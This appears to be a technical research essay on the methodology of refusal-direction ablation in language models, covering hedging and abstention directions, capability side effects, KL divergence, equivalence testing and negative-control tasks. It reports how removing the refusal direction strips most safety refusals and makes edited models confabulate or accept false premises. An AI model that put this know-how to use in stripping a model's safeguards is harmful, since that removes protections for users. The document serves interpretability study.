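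| Source of the confidence score | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, ordinary prompt | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Wording, told to hedge if unsure | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Stated number | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Repeated samples | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

No measure is best in every column, and none can replace the others in an ablation study. Decisiveness shows whether the edit removed hedging, while repeated samples help show whether it also changed the uncertainty the hedges expressed.

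### The verbal uncertainty direction

Ji and colleagues looked for a hedging direction in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They told each model to hedge if it was uncertain, sampled several answers to each question, and had Llama-3.1-70B score the answers for verbal uncertainty. For each layer, they then computed the difference in mean activations at the last token of the question between the questions with the highest and lowest average scores. From the middle layers onwards, the three datasets gave similar directions.

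Adding the direction to the activations made answers more uncertain in all three models, and subtracting it made them firmer, though Qwen responded less. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. Ji and colleagues call the subtraction "removing" the feature, but they subtract a fixed amount. As with refusal, this doesn't hold hedging constant.

Ji and colleagues also compared verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA, so wording and variation across samples are different quantities. Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic entropy still improved predictions of which of Llama's answers were wrong, raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA but only from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA.

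On TriviaQA, questions that produce hedged answers also tend to be ones on which the model's answers vary. The difference-in-means direction may therefore represent not only the model's tendency to hedge but also some of its actual uncertainty or the difficulty of the questions.

Their experiment on hallucination, meaning false answers that the model presents as fact, used the direction to add hedges where they seemed to be missing. The strength of the push was

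$$\alpha = \min\big(\max(u_{\text{sem}} - u_{\text{verb}},\ 0),\ \alpha_{\max}\big),$$

where $u_{\text{sem}}$ is rescaled semantic entropy and $u_{\text{verb}}$ is verbal uncertainty. Since $\alpha$ is never negative, this experiment only ever added uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind before and after, averaged over the three datasets. Ji and colleagues treat all the original wrong answers as confident, because hedged ones were rare.

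| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30 per cent on average, relative to their original number. But in three of the four models, the number of declined questions rose more than the number of hedged wrong answers. The direction seems to encode abstention as well as hedging, as one would expect when the judge gives "I don't know" the highest uncertainty score.

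Random vectors of the same size also lowered the rate of confident wrong answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced it on TriviaQA from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent, compared with 19.0 for the fitted direction, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that direction. The fitted direction had a much larger advantage on NQ-Open, where it reduced the rate from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent, compared with 35.2 for random vectors.

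### Directions for stated confidence

A model can state its confidence as a number without hedging. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) built confidence directions from answers, mostly a few tokens long, in which an automated check had found no hedging language. Those directions can't represent hedge words in the answers, so a direction for stated confidence isn't necessarily a hedging direction.

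Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a model's internal representations of stated confidence and accuracy also differ. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, they fitted one linear predictor of how often the model answered a question correctly and another of the confidence it stated. The cosine similarity between the two predictors' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has information about its likely errors that isn't reflected in its stated confidence.

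That conclusion is plausible, but the low cosine is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the two predictions is

$$w_1^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,w_2,$$

which can be large even when $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular. Two predictors can read different coordinates that rise and fall together.

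Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 45 per cent. Steering along the confidence direction moved it to values between 18 and 86 per cent. In this experiment the model only rated its confidence and didn't solve the problems. When it did both in one reply, stronger steering also reduced its accuracy. An edit aimed at expressed confidence can therefore make answers less accurate, and a test in which the model only rates its confidence would not detect this.

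Better calibration also does not show that an edit has removed its target completely. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, in most settings, suppressing an overconfidence direction improved calibration up to a moderate strength, after which the benefit levelled off or reversed. Someone who chose the strength with the best calibration would therefore usually stop before removing the direction completely.

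### Does abstention depend on the safety-refusal direction?

If safety refusal and abstention used the same direction, removing one would remove the other, and a researcher couldn't tell which had affected the result. In the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183.

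Aaliyan then removed each direction and measured the effect on the other behaviour. The strongest removal of the safety direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 98 to 16 per cent. Abstention went from 82 to 88 per cent, and the confidence interval for this change included zero. Most abstention in this model therefore persists without the direction that most safety refusal depends on.

The reverse test is less informative. Aaliyan describes ablation along the abstention direction as weak, even though a linear classifier separated the two sets of abstention prompts perfectly on held-out examples. If removing a direction hardly reduces abstention, the survival of safety refusal doesn't show that refusal is independent of abstention. The cross-ablation results come from one model. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the reported cosines of −0.039 and 0.123 show a similar geometry but not how ablation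 affects behaviour.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds more overlap between the two kinds of refusal. It uses 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, one makes an unsafe request, and the other two are answerable versions of these. Across three models and a further-trained variant of each, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

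The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Matching prompts by topic removes differences that could make two directions look more distinct than they are. But Son and colleagues' topics include access to personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so a question about an invented person's phone number might also trigger some safety refusal, which would make the directions look more alike. Son and colleagues also only added directions, which made models decline answerable prompts. They didn't test whether either kind of refusal survives when the other's direction is removed.

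Itai and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.19 between their directions for harm and missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B, but a safety edit can affect abstention even when the cosine is this low. In one example, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The intact model said that it didn't recall her. After they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Whenever researchers remove refusal, they should therefore also ask the edited model about invented people and works, and count how often it still says that it doesn't know.

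### Designing a hedging ablation

A hedging test needs a direction that separates hedged from plain answers to the same question. Sorting different questions by how much the model hedges, as Ji and colleagues did, mixes hedging with difficulty. Miao and Ungar avoided this problem for stated confidence by asking each question under 11 prompts that called for different confidence levels and taking the difference within each question. Researchers could do the same for hedging, leaving out every reply that declines to answer. This direction might partly represent the instruction to sound sure or unsure, so it should also be tested on questions without that instruction.

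The intact model must hedge on the test questions, or there is no hedging to remove. The models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 almost never hedged unless the prompt asked them to. If newer models also need such an instruction, it must appear in both the treated and untreated conditions.

Overlap between the hedging direction $\hat h$ and the refusal direction $\hat r$ creates another problem. Removing $\hat h$ from an activation $x$ changes its projection on $\hat r$ to

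$$\hat r^{\mathsf T}x' = \hat r^{\mathsf T}x - (\hat r^{\mathsf T}\hat h)(\hat h^{\mathsf T}x).$$

If the projection on $\hat h$ is 10, removing it changes the refusal projection by 1.9 when the cosine between $\hat h$ and $\hat r$ is 0.19, and by 7.5 when the cosine is 0.75. Researchers can avoid this change at the edited layer by removing only the part of $\hat h$ that is perpendicular to $\hat r$. The edit may still affect later layers in a way that makes the model refuse more or less, so researchers also need to check the model's behaviour.

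After the ablation, answers should be more decisive while the rates of refusal and abstention stay the same. Accuracy should also stay the same on questions with known answers. Calibration is a trickier check, because removing accurate hedges makes the wording worse calibrated even if the edit works perfectly. Suppose that a model gives 50 firm answers, of which 90 per cent are right, and 50 hedged answers, of which 50 per cent are right. Readers give the firm answers a probability of 95 per cent and the hedged ones 50 per cent. The ECE of the wording is

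$$0.5 \times |0.90 - 0.95| + 0.5 \times |0.50 - 0.50| = 0.025.$$

If the edit makes all 100 answers equally firm, readers assign each one a 95 per cent chance of being right, but only 70 are. The ECE therefore rises to 0.25, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. To test whether the edit changed the uncertainty itself, researchers should compute calibration from the agreement between repeated samples, which this edit should leave unchanged.

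It makes sense to measure the effect of interest again only after that, with and without the treatment, and to repeat the comparison with a random-direction control. The scoring must not confuse hedging with the outcome. If a judge counts "I notice something" as a report of an inner state but not "perhaps I notice something", removing "perhaps" adds reports even though the model claims to notice the same thing. Yona and colleagues' method avoids this by extracting the claim first and then scoring its decisiveness.

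A study of refusal and hedging as separate mediators needs four versions of the model: intact, without refusal, without hedging, and without either. A model that can no longer refuse may hedge instead, so removing refusal alone could leave the effect hidden. The version without either can reveal this if it still passes the accuracy and abstention checks.

### Why firmer wording does not reveal a firm belief

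Suppose a model is asked where an obscure treaty was signed and answers "perhaps Lisbon". In repeated samples it names Lisbon 40 per cent of the time, Madrid 35 per cent and Paris 25 per cent. An edit that removes only "perhaps" makes each reply sound certain, but the model still names the three cities in the same proportions.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with abstention. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found a direction that separated questions on which the model was about to admit ignorance from those it was about to answer wrongly. Kazei then pushed the activations away from abstention on 30 questions that the intact model had declined. The results follow, with the strength of the push given relative to the average length of the activations.

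| Strength of the push | Still declined | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 77% |

At either strength, the model answered only about 7 per cent of the questions correctly. The same intervention left at least 93 per cent of originally correct answers correct, so the errors arose because the model stopped saying that it didn't know, rather than from general damage.

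These questions were unlikely to uncover much hidden knowledge, since all the model's abstentions concerned events after its training data ended. The result comes from one small model, so it doesn't show how often abstention hides knowledge elsewhere. In the experiment described at the start, the models that lost the "Unknown" option did seem to know some of the answers. Knowledge could be distinguished from invention in both experiments because the correct answers were known.

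A firm belief behind a hedge should also be detectable before any edit. If the unedited model outputs "perhaps Lisbon" but names Lisbon in 19 of 20 samples, the hedge probably understates its confidence. This evidence is ambiguous for questions about feelings or political opinions, because a trained habit can produce answers as consistent as a belief would.

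## Holding general capability fixed and measuring side effects

An edit that damages a model can change a test's result even if refusal played no part in the original effect. Suppose the intact model reports an inner state in 10 per cent of untreated trials and 40 per cent of treated ones. The edit leaves refusal alone but replaces half of the replies with "yes" or "no" at random. The rates become $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$ per cent and $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 50 = 45$ per cent. The gap falls from 30 points to 15 and the odds ratio from 6.0 to 1.9, which looks like partial mediation by refusal on both scales. In general, if a share $d$ of the replies becomes random in both conditions, a gap of $g$ shrinks to $(1-d)\,g$.

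An edit can also have milder *off-target effects*, meaning that it changes something other than the behaviour it was meant to remove. These effects can mislead in the same way, so researchers have to measure how much else the edit changed.

### Benchmark scores

Arditi and colleagues gave each of their 13 models a set of standard benchmarks before and after orthogonalising the weights. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, ARC of school science questions, and GSM8K of arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

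| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

These figures from 2024 are a useful baseline. MMLU, ARC and GSM8K scores moved by at most 1.5 points in these rows, but some smaller models did worse, with Qwen 7B losing 6.3 points on GSM8K and Yi 6B losing 5.9 on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models.

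Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The intact Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. The edited model conceded that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Questions that ask a model about an injected thought or a feeling also contain a premise, so a model that accepts premises more readily will answer "yes" to them more often.

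Later comparisons found small changes in some models and large ones in others. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Removing the refusal direction changed the score by 0.7 points or less in five of them and lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Removing a random direction never changed the score by more than 0.6 points. But the models had only four tokens to answer, so this test couldn't detect damage to longer reasoning.

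Mathematical performance seems to decline most. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* compared three ways of making the edit in three models. In Yi-1.5-9B, one method cut the GSM8K score from 70.9 to 52.1 per cent and MMLU by only 1.6 points. Another raised GSM8K to 72.4 per cent and cut MMLU by 0.7 points. GSM8K scores may change more because a single wrong step can spoil a multi-step solution. The study ran each edit only once, but the 18.8-point fall is far larger than the benchmark's standard error of about 1.3 points.

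The losses Yamaguchi and colleagues found in reasoning models were also on hard problems, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. These losses suggest that the refusal direction partly overlaps with general ability. If the behaviour under test requires several steps of reasoning, a stable MMLU score isn't enough to show that the relevant capability was held fixed.

### Loss, KL divergence and coherence

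A benchmark measures only whether an answer is right. Cross-entropy loss can reveal smaller changes because it depends on the probability of every token, but the size of the change depends on the text used. On The Pile, a collection of web text, ablation changed the loss by at most 0.027 in any model Arditi and colleagues tested. On the unmodified models' own replies to harmless instructions, the largest change was in Yi 34B, where the loss rose by 0.068, from 0.191 to 0.259.

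Web text can be a poor test for a chat model. The intact Gemma 7B had a loss of 0.201 on its own replies but 5.975 on The Pile, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.25 per cent. When a model already predicts a text this badly, damage from an edit may not raise the loss much.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the two models' complete predictions for the next token. If $P(t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$ and $Q(t)$ the edited model's probability, then

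$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the edit changes their probabilities from 80 and 20 per cent to 60 and 40. The divergence is then $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.092. Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate direction whose removal gave an average divergence of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts, so a change of this size would have passed. The directions they chose had average divergences between 0.014 and 0.092.

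The formula isn't symmetric. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.105, which is above the limit. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* puts the intact model first, while Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, puts the edited model first. Values from different papers are hard to compare because both the order and the prompts differ.

More seriously, these studies computed the divergence only for the first token of the reply. The same editing method gave a divergence of 0.043 in DeepSeek-7B and 0.317 in Mistral-7B, yet the GSM8K score fell by 4.5 points in DeepSeek and hardly at all in Mistral. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports a divergence of only 0.10 in a model whose general benchmark scores fell by an average of 12.3 per cent.

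For a coherence rating, a person or a judge model reads the whole reply and scores whether it is fluent and on topic. This would catch the repetition that Dang and Ngo found in an edited Gemma-2-9B, but it gives top scores to fluent false answers, such as those some models produce after researchers ablate political refusal. Arditi and colleagues used several measures of coherence because they consider every one flawed. Using several helps only if they miss different problems, so it makes sense to combine a reasoning benchmark, KL divergence on harmless prompts, and a reading of complete replies.

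### The smallest edit that removes refusal

If two edits are equally good at stopping the model from refusing the test questions, the one that changes less elsewhere gives the better test, because it leaves fewer other explanations for the result. Researchers should choose an edit based on how it affects refusals and responses to harmless prompts, before they measure the effect of interest. Otherwise they may unintentionally pick the edit that gives the answer they expected.

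Repeating the measurement at several intervention strengths can also help separate the effects of removing refusal from those of damaging the model's general capability. If the effect changes while refusals are disappearing, then stays constant as benchmark scores continue to fall, damage is an unlikely explanation. If the effect keeps changing along with the benchmark scores, damage is the more likely explanation.

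The direction may itself contain more than refusal. Cristofano treats the difference in means as a mixture,

$$r = s + \sum_k \alpha_k a_k,$$

where $s$ is the refusal signal and each $a_k$ is a direction for something worth protecting, such as logic, mathematics or coding, or for a feature of style. Each $a_k$ is a difference in means from two small sets of about 10 to 15 prompts. A regression then estimates how much of $r$ these directions can predict, and the method subtracts that part:

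$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \|r - A w\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2, \qquad \tilde r = r - A\hat w.$$

The columns of $A$ are the protected directions, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Take $r = (3,\ 4)$ and one protected direction, $(1,\ 0)$. With $\lambda = 0$, the weight on that direction is 3, and the cleaned vector is $(0,\ 4)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight is 2 and the cleaned vector is $(1,\ 4)$, so some of the protected component stays in the edit.

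In Qwen3-VL-4B, standard ablation and the cleaned edit both eliminated refusal on the test prompts, but the KL divergence from the intact model was 2.088 after standard ablation and 0.044 after the cleaned edit. Across five models, the cleaned edit raised perplexity ($e$ to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text by an average of only 0.02.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the cleaning. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the regression on concept directions explained only about 3.5 per cent of the refusal vector in the first pass, so the cleaned vector must have been almost parallel to the original. The method also adjusts the edit's strength by layer and repeats the edit in several passes, and either could have reduced the disturbance. For mathematics and code, Cristofano measured perplexity on the benchmark texts instead of checking whether the models could solve the problems, and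 didn't report this perplexity for standard ablation.

The choice of protected directions is also a problem for tests that rely on the model admitting ignorance. Cristofano counts expressions of uncertainty about knowledge as part of refusal. After the first pass, Qwen3-VL-2B moved from "I cannot allow this" towards "I do not know this", and later passes weakened that signal too. Researchers running such a test would have to add admissions of ignorance to the protected list.

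### Why "no significant change" does not mean equality

Benchmark scores have sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. A score $p$ on $n$ questions, each either right or wrong, then has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. At 75 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 1.19 points. If two such scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.19 = 1.69$ points and a 95 per cent margin of error of $1.96 \times 1.69$, or about 3.3 points. An edit could therefore lower the model's accuracy by three points without the difference being statistically significant.

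Arditi and colleagues write that the edited models' scores lay within the 99 per cent confidence intervals of the original scores, except on TruthfulQA and for two of the models. This criterion is easier to meet on a small benchmark, where the interval is wider. With 400 questions and 80 per cent accuracy, the interval extends about 5 percentage points each way.

Paired tests are more precise because both models answer the same questions. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the intact model gets right and $c$ the number that only the edited model gets right. The drop in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

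$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test from 1947 as the matching significance test for pass-or-fail results. Its statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

After the edit, Llama-3 8B fell from 75.9 to 74.3 per cent on GSM8K, a loss of 21 questions. The two scores don't show how many individual answers changed, so the table compares two invented possibilities:

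| | Few answers change | Many answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Right only in the intact model | 41 | 121 |
| Right only in the edited model | 20 | 100 |
| Drop in accuracy | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 95% interval for the drop | 0.4 to 2.7 | −0.6 to 3.8 |
| McNemar statistic | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 90% interval for the drop | 0.6 to 2.6 | −0.3 to 3.4 |

The drop is significant when few answers change but not when many do, even though the edit disturbed the model more in the second column.

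*Equivalence testing* suits this purpose better. Before the experiment, researchers choose the largest change they would accept, called the equivalence margin. They claim equivalence only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies within that margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. With a margin of 3 points either way, the model passes when few answers change and fails when many do. A statistically significant drop can therefore be small enough to ignore, while a non-significant one can be too uncertain to rule out real damage.

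The formula for random replies gives a rough guide to the margin. Random replies are almost never right on GSM8K, so a fall from 75 to 72 per cent would mean that the edit spoiled 4 per cent of the answers. The same damage would shrink a 30-point gap by 1.2 points. Yi-1.5-9B lost about a quarter of its correct answers, and that much damage would shrink the gap by about 8 points. This calculation assumes that the edit does as much damage on the test questions as on the benchmark, which may be false. Questions with known answers in the same format as the test would be a better check.

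Studies that compare the intact model, the edited model and a random-direction control make several comparisons at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, analyses all the models together and corrects for the number of comparisons. This correction can affect which differences count as significant. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs.

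Correcting for multiple comparisons, though, makes damage from an edit harder to detect, because it requires stronger evidence before a change counts as significant. "No significant change" after correction is therefore even weaker evidence that the original and edited models perform equally than the same result without correction.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested what a measurement can detect. Kaplan first compared two independent samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then fine-tuned models on medical advice with a rising share of harmful advice to see how large a shift the questions could pick up. The fine-tuning changed only some traits, so an overall score would have missed the change. An average over many benchmarks could hide an ablation's effects in the same way.

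Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a side effect. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its behaviour barely changed until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. These experiments used fine-tuning rather than ablation, but they are a good reason to test an edited reasoning model with reasoning both on and off.

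### Random directions and stricter controls

A random-direction control repeats an edit along an unrelated direction to test whether any similar edit would have produced the same result. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used this control on models that answer spoken requests. They measured the refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for first tokens that open refusals with its scores for first tokens that open compliant replies. Removing the fitted refusal direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the margin by 7.10, while removing random directions changed it by at most 0.02.

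The comparison with a random direction is weak evidence because removing a random direction barely changes the activations. A random unit vector in a space of $n$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/n$ with any given activation. If activations have 3,584 numbers, the typical cosine is about $1/60$, so the removed component is usually less than 2 per cent as long as the activation. The component along the fitted refusal direction can be much larger, in which case the control mostly shows that a very small edit has little effect. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by moving each activation as far along the random direction as the real edit moves it along the refusal direction.

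A stricter control applies the whole fitting procedure to two sets of harmless prompts, so the resulting direction reflects ordinary differences between sets of text rather than a difference in harm. Foo and Lee did this with eight different splits. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The result was ambiguous under the decision rule they had set in advance, though they note that these changes are small compared with 7.10.

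But the 7.10 may be inflated. The harmful prompts were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so the fitted direction could also have captured the difference in style. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally written harmless prompts, removing it lowered the margin by 1.79, slightly less than the largest change from a harmless direction. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but comparing against a random direction would not have revealed the problem. The refitted direction still had far more effect at layer 16 than at layer 8, where it changed the margin by 0.03, so the evidence about location is stronger.

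If the fitted direction were no different in kind from $K$ control directions, it would still have the largest effect with probability $1/(K+1)$. With eight controls this probability is one in nine, and lowering it to the usual 5 per cent level takes at least 19 controls. A mediation test should also apply each control direction with and without the treatment, so that researchers can compare how much each direction changes the gap between the two conditions, as well as the overall level of the outcome.

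### A task on which the model never refuses

An edit that removes only refusal should change nothing on a task that the intact model never refuses. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) uses stock-market prediction as such a *negative-control task*. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read the same prewritten reports from four analysts and the same prewritten debate between experts, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall. It also gave a time horizon, a confidence between 0 and 1, the main risks, and a one-sentence "confession" of the case against its own decision.

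Fafuła tested the official versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, and edited versions of both from a single outside publisher. The predictions covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five samples for each company and week. This gave 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in all. The two intact models made all of their 10,800 predictions without refusing once. The edited models nevertheless behaved differently:

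| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions ("although", "but") per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

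Fafuła calculated the 95 per cent intervals in brackets by resampling whole weeks, because predictions from the same week depend on the same market news. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a benchmark's standard error about three times too small.

The optimism is the most convincing result. Fafuła had predicted it, and it appeared in both model families and for both large and medium-sized companies. The stock market's rise over the period can't explain the difference, since the intact and edited models were given the same evidence. The edited models were also more optimistic than the intact ones in weeks when the market fell.

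The edit moved stated confidence in opposite directions in the two models. If it had simply made them less inhibited, both should have become more confident. Gemma's average confidence barely changed, but the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 per cent. The edit did not change how consistently the models decided. With or without it, repeating a prediction produced a different answer in only 5 to 9 per cent of cases.

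After refusal ablation, uncertainty words became rarer and concessions more common in both the Gemma and Qwen families. When both kinds were counted in one list, hedging rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen. Whether hedging appears to rise or fall after a refusal ablation can therefore depend on which words are counted, which matters for anyone studying refusal and hedging separately.

Fafuła concludes that these changes are collateral damage, since there was no refusal to remove. That seems right, but even on a task without refusals, the model's activations can have a non-zero component along the refusal direction, which ablation sets to zero. If the direction also represents harm or danger, removing it might weaken the effect of bad news in the analysts' reports and so make the model's output more optimistic. Nobody has tested this explanation. Fafuła suggests measuring the overlap between the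 refusal direction and a direction for optimism.

Fafuła also argues that the edit didn't make the models less capable, because every reply had the required format and Qwen's instruction-following scores didn't change. These are weak tests of capability, and the study ran no reasoning benchmarks. Prediction accuracy couldn't have revealed poorer judgement either, because no version of either model did better than chance.

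The study is a single-author draft that tests two model families on one task, in Polish, with one assigned role. One publisher made both edited models, and its procedure isn't fully public. The study doesn't include a version edited along a random direction, so the results show that these edited models behave differently, but not that the refusal direction is responsible.

Several of the findings are also exploratory. The data confirmed only one of the three preregistered hypotheses, the one about optimism. Fafuła had expected the edited models to give fewer confidence ratings of 0.45 or below, but almost none of the versions gave any ratings that low. Fafuła also finalized the list of uncertainty words after the experiment, when it should have been finalized beforehand.

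Even so, a shift of 7 to 12 points in a simple two-way choice could hide a modest effect in a test of self-reports. Comparing against untreated trials cancels such a shift if it is the same in both conditions. Subtracting the shift seen on a negative-control task is riskier, because the side effect may differ between tasks. Even within the two-way choice task, Gemma's optimism rose by 14.3 points for large companies and 11.1 for medium-sized ones, though that difference may be noise.

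### Checking that only the edit differs

In Fafuła's first run, the edited Gemma model received a garbled prompt because its publisher had supplied an older chat template, which wrapped the instructions in brackets and replaced the line breaks with code symbols. Fafuła found this error, which was unrelated to refusal, by comparing the prompts token by token, then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 predictions again with the correct template.

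An earlier pilot had a different fault, because its intact and edited models were quantised differently. *Quantisation* stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. The pilot suggested that the edit removed low-confidence predictions, but in the comparison without this fault, the edited Gemma made more of them than the intact one.

Researchers who use a model edited by someone else need to compare its configuration, tokenizer and template with the original's, and run both models at the same numerical precision with the same software. They should also check that both models receive identical tokens. Comparing token counts is a quick first check, and for Qwen the counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by editing the intact model's activations themselves, because both conditions then use the same files.

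## What a changed or unchanged result after an ablation shows

Even when an edit leaves general capability intact, the measured effect (the difference between treated and untreated prompts) can change for reasons unrelated to refusal. It can also stay the same even though refusal contributes to it. The table lists the five possible results, each with the rival explanation most likely to mislead.

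| Effect after the ablation | What the result supports | Main rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | The effect depends on something the edit removed | The direction also carried other content that the effect needs | Remove refusal and the other content separately |
| Shrinks | Refusal accounts for part of the effect | Damage made the replies more random | Questions with known answers in the same format |
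| Stays the same | The effect doesn't need this direction | Some refusal remains, or later layers compensate | Count remaining refusals on the test questions and compare later layers before and after |
| Grows | Refusal was suppressing the effect | The edit shortened the activations, which amplifies every other signal | Restore the original length and measure again |
| Appears where there was none | Refusal was hiding the effect | The edited model invents answers, or the edit opened an unused pathway | Check answers against known facts and repeat with the projection at an ordinary value |

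### Directions that carry more than refusal

Suppose the projection onto the removed direction is $p = s + c$, where $s$ is the strength of refusal and $c$ is something else, such as how dangerous the topic seems or whether the question is about the model itself. Ablation removes both, so if the treatment works by changing $c$, its effect disappears even though refusal played no part. Patching has the same problem because it copies both.

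A study of self-reports could separate self-reference from refusal by using prompts that involve one without the other, as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness and refusal. These could be questions about the model that it answers freely and questions on other subjects that it refuses. They would give one direction for self-reference and another for refusal. If the effect survives removal of the self-reference direction but not of the refusal direction, refusal is the better explanation.

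There is some evidence that a refusal direction can be fairly specific. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed one from OLMo-3-7B. The refusal rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, while the moral judgement scores with and without the edit were 0.73 and 0.75. The edit doesn't seem to work by disrupting moral judgement, at least in this model. However, the initial refusal rate was low, so the edit had little refusal to remove.

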